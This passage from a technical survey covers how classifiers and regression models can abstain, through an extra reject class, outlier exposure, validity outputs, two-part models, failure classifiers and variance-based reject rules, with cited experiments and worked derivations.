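| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.8 | 2.0 | 42.9 | 40.5 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 12.1 | 0.1 | 57.5 | 9.3 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 17.3 | 0.2 | 49.8 | 23.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.7 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 13.3 |

The extra class did much better on scenes. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse on noise, but its results there varied so much between training runs (a standard deviation of 14.7 points) that the difference means little. House numbers remained difficult for CIFAR-100 networks. To decline 95% of the house numbers, the network with an extra class would also have to decline about two in five of the photographs it should answer.

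Results on text were even less consistent. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using Wikipedia sentences as outliers. The network had to decline only 0.06% of film reviews to catch 95% of restaurant reviews, but it had to decline 70.9% of film reviews to catch 95% of image captions.

The figures for outlier exposure on images came from the original paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same network design, outliers and training schedule for both methods, and the two then performed almost equally. When set to accept 95% of ordinary images, networks with the extra class also accepted 19.3% of outliers, averaged over five settings, and those trained with outlier exposure accepted 19.5%. Ordinary networks accepted 60.8%.

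### Can one class cover every kind of outlier?

Thulasidasan and colleagues discuss an objection from earlier researchers, who argued that an extra class forces all outliers into one region of the network's feature space. The raw score for class K + 1 is a weighted sum of the features in the last layer:

zₖ₊₁ = w · h(x) + b

Here h(x) is the list of features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The score is high only when the features point in roughly the same direction as w. The features of a new kind of outlier might point elsewhere, and the network would then answer instead of abstaining.

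Thulasidasan and colleagues reply that the method works well in practice, though not perfectly. Their results show that one class can catch several kinds of outlier absent from training. This is possible because the network also learns the features, so it can map very different images to the same region. But it learns to do this only for its training outliers, and the results for house numbers and image captions show that it may not do the same for others.

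Bitterwolf and colleagues show how much the type of outlier matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with an extra class, using outliers from OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. They switched from Tiny Images partly because its creators had withdrawn it over offensive content. The table gives false negative rates, in percent, when each gate accepts 95% of ordinary images. The gate in the last column uses the same network as the gate in the third, but abstains when the highest probability among the ten ordinary classes is low.

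| Test outliers | Ordinary network, softmax confidence | Extra class, probability of class K + 1 | Extra class, highest ordinary probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from OpenImages | 63.7 | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 76.0 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| House numbers | 47.9 | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Tiny Images | 53.4 | 56.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 55.2 |

The network abstained on nearly every new image from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, but it answered 72% of the CIFAR-100 images. An ordinary network trained without outliers answered fewer. One likely reason for the failure on CIFAR-100 is that CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images contain the same type of small web photograph. The network may have learned to recognise the look of OpenImages instead of checking whether an image shows one of its ten classes.

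Some of those answers may also be reasonable. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks and CIFAR-10 has one for trucks, so "truck" is arguably a correct answer for a pickup, but the benchmark counts it as a false negative.

Using the highest ordinary probability as the score made the network less dependent on its training outliers. To score high, an input has to look ordinary and fit one of the classes well. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend this score when developers don't know what outliers to expect, although it missed more of the easy outliers.

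### Outliers that resemble ordinary inputs

A network that estimates bone age from hand X-rays can learn to reject a photo of a flower more easily than an X-ray of a foot. Training it to abstain on photos of everyday objects might only teach it to reject images that aren't X-rays, so it would still estimate a bone age from a foot X-ray.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) found that an extra class was very effective for a task with a narrow range of images. The network sorted photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and "healthy". With only 1,600 varied photographs as training outliers, it separated leaves almost perfectly from cars, textures and flowers, none of which came from the training collection. For flowers, FPR95 was 0.1%, compared with 84.7% for outlier exposure and 100% for an ordinary network.

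This doesn't prove that an extra class is better than outlier exposure, because Shah trained the networks differently. Outlier exposure started from a classifier already trained on leaves, whereas the network with an extra class was trained on leaves and outliers together. It also had a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of a softmax, so every class could get a low probability at once. That change alone, without any outliers, reduced FPR95 for flowers from 100% to 74.5%.

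The task is harder when ordinary images and outliers come from the same collection. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trained a network to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, using images from 800 other ImageNet classes as outliers. With outlier exposure, the average FPR95 on several other collections was 69.2%. A new method reduced FPR95 to 63.6% but separated outliers from ordinary images less well overall. Its chance of ranking a random outlier and a random ordinary image correctly was 80.8%, down from 85.8% with outlier exposure.

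Developers can try to produce difficult outliers artificially. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a method called MixOE, which blends each ordinary image with an outlier:

blend = λ · (ordinary image) + (1 − λ) · (outlier)

The network learns to be less confident on the blends, which lie between the two groups. Adding noise to ordinary images is less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

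*VX-One* (2026) compares artificial and real outliers in a system that classifies attacks on computer networks. When the training outliers were real records of a new family of attacks, the system abstained on 76% to 90% of that family, depending on the weight of the outlier loss. When they were ordinary records with random noise added, it abstained on only 35%. The real outliers came from the same family used in the test, so the higher figures measure how well the system learns a known type of outlier, not whether it would catch one it had not seen.

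Test outliers need to come from different sources than the training outliers to show how well a classifier performs on unknown types. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) divides the outlier datasets into two groups, trains on one and tests on the other.

*BootOOD* (2025) warns that accommodating many kinds of outlier can also reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In the experiments above, however, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% with and without the extra class, and accuracy on apple leaves rose from 93.4% to 94.4% with it. But the balance between the two losses matters. When Shah gave outlier exposure too much weight and changed the network too quickly, the network began to spread its probability evenly over the classes for apple leaves as well. With a confidence threshold, such a network would abstain on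 nearly everything.

Developers who have no suitable outliers can use distance from the training data instead. In *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025), the classifier predicts a class, then finds the nearest training example of that class in its feature space. It abstains if the distance is extreme for that class. This method does not depend on a particular set of outliers, but the classifier would still answer if the network's features for a foot were close to those for a hand. Developers who had X-rays of feet could add them to the training set with the label K + 1, which would teach the network features that distinguish feet from hands.

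## How a regression model can output "no answer"

Developers can let a classifier abstain by adding an extra class, but any number a regression model returns looks like an answer. To represent "no answer" (⊥), they can reserve one number for it, add a separate output for validity, divide the possible answers into bins, or train a language model that writes its answers as tokens. Reserving a number is the easiest change, but it fails on inputs whose validity is in doubt.

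### Why a reserved number fails

Suppose developers add invalid images to a bone-age network's training set, label each one −1, and read any negative output as an abstention. One test image is an X-ray so blurred that half of all experts would decline to rate it, while the other half would give ratings with a mean of 120 months. Let q be the chance that an input is invalid, r the reserved value and μ the mean of the valid answers. Under squared loss, an output of a costs on average

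q · (a − r)² + (1 − q) · E[(a − Y)²]

where the expectation covers only valid answers Y. The cost is lowest at

a = q · r + (1 − q) · μ

For the blurred X-ray, this is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 120 = 59.5 months, a believable bone age for a child of almost five, though no expert would have given it. The loss itself causes this false negative. Because 59.5 is the best possible output under that loss, more training images of this kind would only bring the network closer to it. Extra data helps only where it lets the network distinguish valid from invalid inputs more reliably.

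The next table gives the best output, in months, for other values of q if experts' ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Chance that the input is invalid | Squared loss, reserved value −1 | Squared loss, reserved value −1,000 | Absolute loss, reserved value −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 118.8 | 108.8 | 119.9 |
| 10% | 107.9 | 8.0 | 118.9 |
| 40% | 71.6 | −328 | 112.3 |
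| 60% | 47.4 | −552 | −1 |
| 90% | 11.1 | −888 | −1 |

With squared loss and a reserved value of −1, the output turns negative only when the input is more than 99.2% likely to be invalid. A reserved value of −1,000 lowers this threshold to 10.7%, but then even a 1% chance that the input is invalid reduces the predicted bone age by 11 months. The threshold also depends on the child's age. It would fall to 1.2% for an infant with an expected bone age of 12 months, so the network would abstain too often on the youngest patients.

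Absolute loss works better because its best output is the median, which jumps to −1 once q passes 50%. But developers can't change that threshold without retraining, and doubt about whether an image is valid still biases the predicted age. A network's output also varies continuously with its input, so some images near the threshold will get outputs between −1 and 112.

Software that tracks the melody in a recording constantly receives invalid inputs, because moments without singing have no pitch. *Comparing Conventional Pitch Detection Algorithms with a Neural Network Approach* (2022) follows the convention of writing "no pitch" as 0.0 Hz. In *Regression-based Melody Estimation with Uncertainty Quantification*, Saxena and Arora (2025) reserved the value −0.521 for these moments on a logarithmic scale where the lowest pitch, 51.91 Hz, is 0 and each octave adds 1. Their network assigns a probability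 to each step of the scale and reports the mean. In some cases the probabilities had one peak at "no pitch" and another at a real pitch, so the mean fell between the two. If the network assigns equal probability to a 220 Hz note and to no singing, the mean is 0.78, or 89 Hz, which is more than an octave below the note.

A reserved number can still be good enough for someone who only wants to avoid failures. *Automated tuning for the parameters of linear solvers* (2023) describes a network that predicts how long a program with given settings takes to solve a set of equations. The paper assigns a fixed time, the third quartile of the solution times, to runs that never reached a solution and to successful runs slower than that. An output near this value could mean a slow run or a failed one, but a user looking for fast settings would avoid both.

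### A separate validity output

Developers can instead give the network two outputs, an answer f(x) and a number s(x) between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the input is valid. Let v be 1 for a valid training example and 0 for an invalid one. The loss is

−[v · log s(x) + (1 − v) · log(1 − s(x))] + w · v · ℓ(f(x), y)

The part in brackets is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no question. The v in the last term makes the regression loss zero for invalid examples, so they don't affect f directly. For the blurred X-ray, the best outputs are s = 0.5 and f = 120. At test time, the model returns f(x) if s(x) reaches a threshold t, and ⊥ otherwise. If the penalty is 1 for answering an invalid input and d for abstaining, and ordinary errors are small enough to ignore, the best threshold is 1 − d, as in Chow's rule.

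Averaging does no harm in the validity output, because the average of 0/1 labels is a probability. *On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) applies this to a lung blood-flow simulator that fails at some settings. It uses one model to predict the simulator's results and another to predict failure, and treats the yes-or-no failure labels as ordinary numbers to save computing time.

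In *Improving Active Learning for Melody Estimation by Disentangling Uncertainties*, Jaiswal, Singh and Arora (2025) compared pitch networks with and without a validity output. They trained the networks on Chinese karaoke and also tested them on Indian classical singing. The table shows the percentage of moments each network handled correctly.

| Design | Karaoke | Indian classical singing |
|---|---|---|
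| Regression on frequency in Hz | 66.7 | 51.1 |
| Regression on pitch rounded to 384 levels | 76.2 | 50.6 |
| Rounded pitch, validity output and masked loss | 84.6 | 69.2 |

When Jaiswal and colleagues added the validity output to the rounded-pitch network, it became better at estimating pitch as well as recognising moments without singing. On the karaoke recordings, accuracy on pitch alone rose from 70.9% to 80.9%. This would be expected if "no pitch" labels had been distorting the answers, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

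*NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) uses a validity output in a network that imitates XFoil, a program that computes the airflow around a wing's cross-section. XFoil reached a solution in 56% of 7.9 million random cases, and the network learned to predict lift, drag and other physical quantities from only those cases. It learned a further output, "analysis confidence", from all the cases, to predict whether XFoil would reach a solution. A real wing would have lift in the failed cases too, so they are invalid only for the task of imitating XFoil. Imitating a solver that failed on different cases would require new validity labels.

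NeuralFoil returns numbers for every input, but a designer can require the confidence to stay above a chosen limit. The largest network's average drag error was 2.0% on test cases that XFoil could solve. That figure doesn't measure how often a confidence limit would reject cases that XFoil couldn't solve.

A validity output can fail on invalid inputs unlike those in its training data. In NeuralFoil, the raw score behind the confidence tends towards a straight line far from the training data, so it could keep rising as inputs became stranger. Sharpe and Hansman therefore subtract a term that grows faster:

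confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(D² − raw score))

Here D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, relative to the data's spread. With a raw score of 30, the confidence is 99% at a distance of 5 but only 0.2% at a distance of 6. The network trains with the distance term in place, so it learns raw scores high enough to offset the term for inputs like those in the training data. The term lowers confidence for inputs far from the training data, but an invalid input close to valid ones could still get high confidence.

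If the validity output misses an invalid input, f(x) can take any value, including one in the normal range of bone ages. Because of the mask, no training example has pushed f towards a particular value on such inputs.

The weight w also has to be chosen carefully, because both losses adjust the layers that the two outputs share. With squared loss, an error of 10 months produces a correction of size 20 at the answer output, while the correction at the validity output's raw score never exceeds 1, so the shared layers would learn mostly about age. Measuring age in years reduces the correction of 20 to about 1.7, so the choice of units affects how well the network learns to abstain. Sharpe and Hansman rescaled their physical outputs to similar ranges and tuned the weights by experiment.

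A simpler mistake is to apply the mask while missing answers are still stored as NaN ("not a number"), which is how software often represents them. Multiplying NaN by zero gives NaN, so the whole loss becomes NaN. Developers have to replace each missing answer with an arbitrary number before applying the mask.

### Two-part models

Statisticians use a similar design, called a two-part or hurdle model, which gives a probability to every possible outcome, including ⊥:

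- the probability of ⊥ is 1 − s(x)
- the probability density of an answer y is s(x) · p(y | x, valid)

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is −log(1 − s(x)) for an invalid example and −log s(x) − log p(y | x, valid) for a valid one. In deriving the loss for one of their pitch networks, Saxena and Arora show that this is binary cross-entropy plus a masked regression loss with w = 1.

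Writing the loss this way settles the balance between its parts. If p is a normal distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation σ, the regression loss is

(y − f(x))² / (2σ²) + log σ

plus a constant. With σ = 8 months, an error of 10 months now sends back a correction of 10/64, or about 0.16, instead of 20. The balance can still go wrong if the network underestimates σ. At σ = 1, the same error sends back a correction of 10.

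At test time, the model can weigh invalidity and ordinary error together. It abstains when

(1 − s(x)) · c + s(x) · (expected loss on a valid input) > d

where c is the cost of answering an invalid input and d the cost of abstaining. Estimating the expected loss on valid inputs is a separate problem, which variance thresholds and learned gates address.

The typical mistake with a two-part model is to report its overall mean. In a model of household spending on cars, "no purchase" means spending zero, so multiplying the chance of a purchase by the expected price gives a useful average. For the blurred X-ray, the same calculation counts "no answer" as zero months and gives 0.5 × 120 = 60 months, which is the same failure that the reserved value produced.

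Saxena and Arora compared their two-part network with two networks that used a reserved value, and with an existing regression method. The two-part network was the best at estimating both the melody and its own uncertainty.

### Failure classifiers for simulators

The validity model can also be entirely separate from the regressor. Engineers use this arrangement when a simulator crashes on some designs because of unknown limits, which they call hidden constraints. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) gives the example of a simulation that takes the logarithm of its input. The simulation fails for zero and negative numbers, but if the search program has no information about the logarithm, these failures show up only when it tries such inputs.

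*Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints* (Bussemaker, Saves et al., 2025) searched for good designs with as few simulations as possible, using regression models trained on earlier simulations to help choose the next design. It tried several ways of handling failed designs and repeated each search 16 times. The table shows average changes relative to leaving failed designs out of the training data. The middle column measures the distance from the best known result, summed over the whole search, so a larger reduction is better.

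| Treatment of failed designs | Distance from best result | Failed simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute the worst successful result | −9% | −61% |
| Substitute the mean of the five nearest successes | −35% | −23% |
| Substitute a pessimistic prediction | −33% | −48% |
| Predict failures with a separate classifier (random forest) | −44% | −61% |

Substituted values helped, but the random forest, which combines many decision trees, led to the best searches. It trains on every design, each labeled as a success or failure, while the regressors train only on the successes. The models share no weights, so learning to predict failure can't make the regressors' predictions worse. With the forest, training and choosing designs took 83% longer than when the team ignored failures.

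Searches went best with a low threshold, and Bussemaker and colleagues chose to simulate any design with at least a 25% chance of success. Higher thresholds prevented more failures but slowed the search, because finding the boundary between working and failing designs requires some failures. A clinic learns nothing useful from a bone age estimated from an image of a flower, so it would want a much higher threshold.

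The method found the best known design for a jet engine within 300 simulations, even though about half of randomly chosen designs failed. An evolutionary algorithm had used 3,250 simulations. Early in a search, though, the classifier has few examples and can misplace the boundary between valid and failing designs, which matters most when the best design lies close to the failures.

*QROSS* (2021) uses one network to make both predictions about a program that searches for solutions to optimisation problems. One output estimates the chance that the program will find a solution that meets the constraints. The others predict the quality of the solutions, which is undefined when the program finds none.

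### Bins with one for "none"

A regression model can also divide the possible answers into bins and predict a probability for each. For bone ages up to 19 years, this might mean 228 monthly bins plus one for "none", all in a single softmax. The loss is −log q_k for a valid example in bin k and −log q_none for an invalid one. If s = 1 − q_none, then

−log q_k = −log s − log(q_k / s)

so this is again a two-part model. At test time, it should abstain if q_none reaches a threshold. Otherwise it should average the age bins alone, after dividing their probabilities by s. For the blurred X-ray, that average is 120.

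To decide whether to abstain, the model should compare q_none with the total probability of all ages, not with the probability of the most likely bin. If ratings have a standard deviation of 8 months, even the most likely monthly bin holds only about 5% of them, so a model that compared single bins would abstain as soon as the probability of "none" passed about 5%. Smaller bins would lower that limit further.

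Saxena and Arora corrected the false pitches in their reserved-value network with a rule that applies when "no pitch" and a real pitch both have a peak of at least 1%. The rule deletes the lower peak and rescales the rest. Because it compares single bins, it can delete a broad peak at a real pitch and keep a narrow one at "no pitch", even when the broad peak has more probability in total.

The pitch tracker in *RMVPE* (2023) averages only the most probable of its 360 bins and the four on each side, so a distant peak can't change the answer. It decides whether a pitch is present by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, set to 0.5 by default. *Cross-domain Neural Pitch and Periodicity Estimation* (2023) uses a threshold on how periodic the sound is. Such a threshold is easy to set, but there may be no value that works well. *Fine-Grained and Interpretable Neural Speech Editing* (2024)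 reports that no periodicity threshold removed the noise where speech had no pitch without also changing parts that had one.

### Numbers written as tokens

*OmniPred* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model to predict experimental results from a text description of the experiment's settings. The model writes a number as special tokens for its sign, digits and exponent, so 72.5 becomes a plus sign, 7, 2, 5 and an exponent of −1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on each token. At test time, the software allows only number tokens, draws 64 answers and reports their median.

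With this restriction, adding an abstention token to the vocabulary would have no effect, because the software would give it a probability of zero however often it appeared in training. Song and colleagues had examples suitable for teaching abstention, because some users had marked experiments as "infeasible", for instance when a computer ran out of memory. They removed these from the data but noted that later work could extend the number format to cover them.

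Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Regression Language Models for Code* to predict how much memory a program needs or how fast it runs. They trained the model only on programs that had run successfully or passed a coding site's checks, and its decoder always produces a number, so it would give a memory estimate even for a program that can't run.

A failed run is not always a good example of ⊥. In one collection, about 5,500 of 18,200 programs failed to run, mostly because the testing software supplied the wrong inputs. Training on those failures would have taught the model about the testing software. Bussemaker and colleagues likewise exclude failures caused by software licences or network problems.

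Removing the restriction altogether can also cause problems. Akhauri and colleagues trained two small general-purpose language models to write numbers as ordinary text, but they often produced units, words or malformed numbers. Their predictions of memory use had rank correlations of about 0.15 and 0.17 with the true values, compared with about 0.90 for the specialised model. The models differed in other ways too, so the missing restriction may explain only part of the gap.

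A safer change is to let the model output ⊥ in place of the sign at the start of a number, which ends the answer. There seems to be no published test of this design for regression, so this section derives its properties from the loss. An invalid example has a loss of −log P(⊥ | x), and a valid one has the usual sum over the tokens of its number. The software can compare P(⊥ | x) at the first step with a threshold, then either abstain or sample answers from the number tokens alone. This is also a two-part model, and it gives abstention its own token instead of a numeric value, similar to the IDK token that Cohen and colleagues use for ordinary text.

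Two details could spoil it. If the software draws 64 answers, discards every ⊥ and reports the median of the rest, it will answer whenever at least one draw is a number. Even with a 90% chance of ⊥ on each draw, that happens 99.9% of the time. The training loss can cause the opposite error. Suppose a number takes six tokens, ⊥ takes one, and developers average the loss within each answer before averaging over answers. The choice of a sign then counts for only a sixth as much as the choice of ⊥, and the best estimate becomes

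P(⊥ | x) = q / (q + (1 − q)/6)

An input with a 10% chance of being invalid would get a 40% probability of ⊥. Giving every token equal weight across the whole batch avoids this.

### Choosing a design

All six designs need examples of invalid inputs, and we shouldn't expect any of them to recognise every new kind. No published experiment appears to test all six on the same task, so the comparison below is based mostly on their loss functions.

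| Design | Training data needed | Gradient conflict | Setting a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved value | Valid examples, and invalid ones with an invented answer | Severe, because ages and the reserved value pull on the same output | Hard, because the limit on q depends on the expected answer |
| Validity output with masked loss | Valid examples, and invalid ones without answers | Only in shared layers, depending on w and the units | Easy, using s(x) on held-out examples |
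| Two-part likelihood | Same as for a validity output | Only in shared layers, with σ setting the balance | Easy, and can include the expected error |
| Separate failure classifier | Same, but can be added to a finished regressor | None | Easy, using the classifier's probability |
| Bins with one for "none" | Same, with enough answers to cover the bins | Moderate, because invalid examples also lower the scores of age bins | Easy with total probabilities, misleading with single bins |
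| Number tokens with ⊥ | Same, with enough numbers to learn the format | Mainly in shared layers, depending on how the loss weights tokens | Easy at the first token, unreliable if the software discards ⊥ samples |

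## Deciding which numerical predictions to withhold

Abstaining can be the right choice for a regression model even when the input is valid, as with a blurred X-ray that experts would rate very differently. Under squared error, the best policy is to abstain when the variance of the plausible answers exceeds the penalty for abstaining. A network can learn to estimate this variance, or it can learn directly when to abstain. Both approaches usually lower the average error on the inputs the model answers, but researchers have developed and tested them almost entirely on valid inputs.

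### The variance rule

Suppose the correct answer Y for an input x is uncertain, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). An answer of a then costs on average

E[(a − Y)²] = (a − μ(x))² + σ²(x)

The best answer is the mean, which makes the first term zero. The second term stays the same whatever the model answers. If abstaining costs c, the model should therefore abstain when

σ²(x) > c

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) proved in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* that it is optimal to abstain when the variance exceeds c, the penalty for abstaining. The penalty is in squared units, so c = 100 means that abstaining is as bad as an error of 10 months. If ratings of an X-ray have a standard deviation of 8 months, the variance is 64 and the model should answer. If blur raises the standard deviation to 12 months, the variance is 144 and the model should abstain.

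With two classes, limiting the variance is equivalent to Chow's rule. If the label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), so a variance limit of 0.16 rejects the same inputs as a confidence threshold of 80%.

A real network's prediction f(x) differs somewhat from μ(x), so the network should abstain when its expected squared error, (f(x) − μ(x))² + σ²(x), is above c. Denis and colleagues show that each wrong decision about whether to abstain adds only the difference between σ²(x) and c to the expected loss, so mistakes do little harm when the two are close. With c = 100, predicting on an X-ray with a variance of 104 adds 4 to the expected loss, while predicting on one with a variance of 400 adds 300.

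It is hard to predict how often a model will abstain for a given c. Denis and colleagues therefore let the developer choose the abstention rate instead:

1. Train a regressor f on labelled examples.
2. Train a second model on the same examples to predict the squared error (y − f(x))², which serves as the variance estimate.
3. Compute this estimate for a separate set of unlabelled inputs, and set the threshold so that the desired share of them exceeds it.

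The expected gap between the actual and chosen abstention rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of unlabelled inputs, so using four times as many inputs halves the gap.

### Predicting a whole distribution

Some models predict a probability for every possible answer. A common way to score them is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If H(u) is the predicted probability that the answer is at most u, and y is the correct answer, then

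CRPS(H, y) = ∫ (H(u) − 1[y ≤ u])² du

The score is zero when the model puts all its probability on y, and it rises as probability moves away from y. Even a model that predicts the true distribution F has an average score of

∫ F(u) · (1 − F(u)) du

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, prove that a model should abstain when the entropy of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) exceeds the penalty for abstaining. They use unlabelled inputs to set the threshold, and their bound on the error in the abstention rate holds for any data distribution.

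The entropy is half the average distance between two random draws from F, so it is measured in months, while the variance is in months squared. For normal distributions the entropy is about 0.56σ and ranks inputs in the same order as the variance, but for other distributions the order can differ. For example, if one X-ray has normally distributed ratings with a standard deviation of 8 months, its variance is 64 and its entropy is 4.5. If another has a 98% chance of a correct answer of 120 months and a 2% chance of 220, its variance is higher, at 196, but its entropy is lower, at 2.0. Compared with the entropy rule, the variance rule is therefore more likely to withhold predictions with rare, large errors than those with frequent, moderate ones.

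### Learning the variance with a second output

A network can learn to estimate its error while it learns to predict. It needs two outputs, μ(x) for the prediction and σ(x) for the uncertainty, and the Gaussian loss used in two-part models:

(y − μ(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + log σ(x)

Suppose the network's root-mean-square error on a certain kind of X-ray is 10 months. The average loss on these images is 3.61 if σ is 5, 2.80 if σ is 10 and 3.12 if σ is 20. The loss is lowest when σ equals the root-mean-square error, so training teaches σ(x)² to estimate the expected squared error, which the rule compares with c. As with a classifier's confidence, the threshold should come from held-out data, because σ may be too small on new inputs.

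Barnes and Barnes (2021), in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*, used such a network as their baseline. They work on climate forecasting, where some states of the ocean make later conditions much easier to predict than others. Their own method also lets σ determine how much the network learns from each example. Its loss, called the abstention loss, is

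−q · log p − α · log q, with q = min(1, (κ/σ)²)

Here p is the normal density that the network assigns to the correct answer, so −log p is the Gaussian loss plus a constant. The network first trains with the Gaussian loss alone, and κ is then set to the 90th percentile of its σ outputs on validation data. An example with σ below κ counts in full. If σ is twice κ, q is 1/4, so the prediction error counts a quarter as much, but the second term adds a penalty of 1.39α. Without this penalty, the network could reduce its loss by assigning every example a large σ. After training, the network abstains when σ exceeds a threshold.

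Developers can keep α constant and let training determine the abstention rate, or they can choose a rate and use a controller to adjust α during training. If the network abstains too often, the controller raises α, which increases the penalty on large values of σ. The controller measures the rate over six batches, or 192 examples, because a single batch of 32 contains only about three answered examples when the target is 90% abstention.

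Barnes and Barnes tested the method on artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each paired with a number calculated from the map. In 29% of the maps, the eastern Pacific was warm, as in a strong El Niño. These maps kept their numbers, but Barnes and Barnes shuffled the numbers among the other maps to make them unpredictable. With α fixed at 0.1, the network made predictions for about 24% of test maps, close to the predictable share. With the controller, the best networks had lower errors than the best baseline networks at every coverage tested, especially below 30%.

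The advantage over the baseline was not always large. Barnes and Barnes stress that simply setting a threshold on σ after ordinary training works well, and a standard technique against overfitting brought the baseline closer to their method. They also used artificial data so that they would know which maps were predictable.

### Should the gate and the regressor train together?

The abstention loss allows the decision to abstain to affect what the regressor learns. *SelectiveNet* had already done this for regression in 2019 by training a selection head alongside its predictor. The paper tested it on predicting the strength of 1,030 concrete samples from their ingredients and age. Its mean squared error fell from 38.45 at full coverage to 26.81 at 50% coverage, which reduces the root-mean-square error by only about a sixth. The mean squared error of a method that reruns a network with random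 neurons switched off fell from 39.01 to 28.90. The paper's text puts SelectiveNet's advantage over this method at 27% to 30% for coverage below 90%, but those figures repeat squared errors from its table. The actual advantage in the table is 1% to 17%.

SelectiveNet trains for a chosen coverage. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* instead starts from a cost c and trains a regressor f and a rejector r together on the loss

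(f(x) − y)² · A(r(x)) + c · B(r(x))

The model answers when r(x) is positive. A is a penalty for accepting an input, and B is a penalty for rejecting it. Both come from ordinary two-class training. Large errors push r(x) down, and the term with B pushes it up. The paper proves that, for suitable penalties, minimizing the loss gives both the correct mean and the variance rule.

Training can fail early on. Nearly all errors are much larger than c at the start, so the rejector may learn to reject every example. A(r(x)) then approaches zero, the regressor stops learning, and the errors never shrink. Training the regressor alone at first prevents this. In an experiment on estimating age from photographs of faces, this initial stage lasted for 40 of the 100 passes through the data.

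The paper also reports how often the model answered when its squared error was above c (false negatives) and how often it abstained when its squared error was below c (over-abstentions). The table shows the results for two tasks, with c equivalent to an error of 0.1 in one and 10 years in the other.

| Measure | Tumour score in tissue images (0 to 1) | Age from faces |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of abstaining | 0.010 | 100 |
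| Average cost, answering everything | 0.0168 | 100.3 |
| Average cost with rejector | 0.0082 | 92.9 |
| Abstention rate | 60% | 58% |
| Abstention recall | 89% | 69% |
| Over-abstention rate | 43% | 52% |

The result for faces is weak. Abstaining at random on 58% of photographs would give a recall and an over-abstention rate of 58%, not far from the rejector's figures. Even a perfect variance rule would make some apparent mistakes, because individual errors depend partly on chance. If an input's errors are normally distributed with a variance equal to c, about 32% of them will exceed the limit.

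Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, argue for training the regressor on all the data first and the rejector afterwards. They prove that joint training can settle on a poor solution, because the rejector does not distinguish errors the regressor could correct from errors it could not. Suppose a network is off by 15 months on infants' X-rays, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 5 months. Its expected squared error is 225 + 25 = 250. If c = 100, the rejector declines these X-rays because 250 exceeds c. They then no longer affect the regressor, so it never corrects the 15-month error. Correcting it would have reduced the expected squared error to 25, which is below c, so the model should have answered.

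Training the regressor separately from the rejector doesn't increase the loss if the regressor is flexible enough to represent the true mean μ(x), a condition Li and colleagues call weak realizability. A regressor that predicts μ(x) is the best one for every possible rejector, so developers can ignore abstention while training it. If the condition doesn't hold, the extra loss is at most the average squared distance between the regressor's prediction f(x) and μ(x), plus the average error in estimating the regressor's expected loss.

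A simple model may still benefit from joint training, because it can concentrate on the inputs it will answer. Li and colleagues give an example with 35 points and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. Trained normally, the classifier gets 24 points right by itself, but it has to pass 20 to a human for the pair to get 34 right. Trained to allow for abstention, it gets only 21 right by itself but has to pass on only 15. A classifier that can draw curves doesn't face this trade-off.

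They also say that two theorems in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* are incorrect as stated because they omit the condition of weak realizability. With that condition added, the two papers are compatible, because the theorems describe where the lowest loss lies and the objection to joint training is that training may not find it.

The experiments are inconclusive. In the next table, Li and colleagues compare mean squared errors on answered inputs when each system aims to abstain on 30% of inputs. The third and fourth columns show results for an ordinary network trained on all the training examples, with a rejector added later.

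| Dataset | SelectiveNet | Ordinary network, selection head | Ordinary network, predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 45.16 | 35.92 | 33.35 |
| Airfoil | 4.85 | 6.12 | 6.55 |
| Parkinsons | 12.13 | 13.56 | 6.94 |
| Energy | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.25 |

SelectiveNet did better on Airfoil and slightly better on Energy, but worse on Concrete. The error of 45.16 on Concrete is much higher than the 27.94 that *SelectiveNet* reports at the same coverage, so differences in set-up may matter as much as the choice between joint and separate training. The results in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* favour joint training. In 16 of 17 comparisons on four small datasets, its method had a lower error than a separately trained network with a variance threshold at roughly the same abstention rate.

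### SelPI: an interval, a value and two gates

Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, present SelPI, a network that learns a prediction, an interval around it and when to abstain. For each input, it outputs a lower bound L, an upper bound U and a number v between 0 and 1 that places the prediction inside the interval:

prediction = v · U + (1 − v) · L

If the bounds are 100 and 140 months and v = 0.25, the prediction is 110 months. The goal of training is narrow intervals that contain the correct answer 95% of the time, a share called the capture rate.

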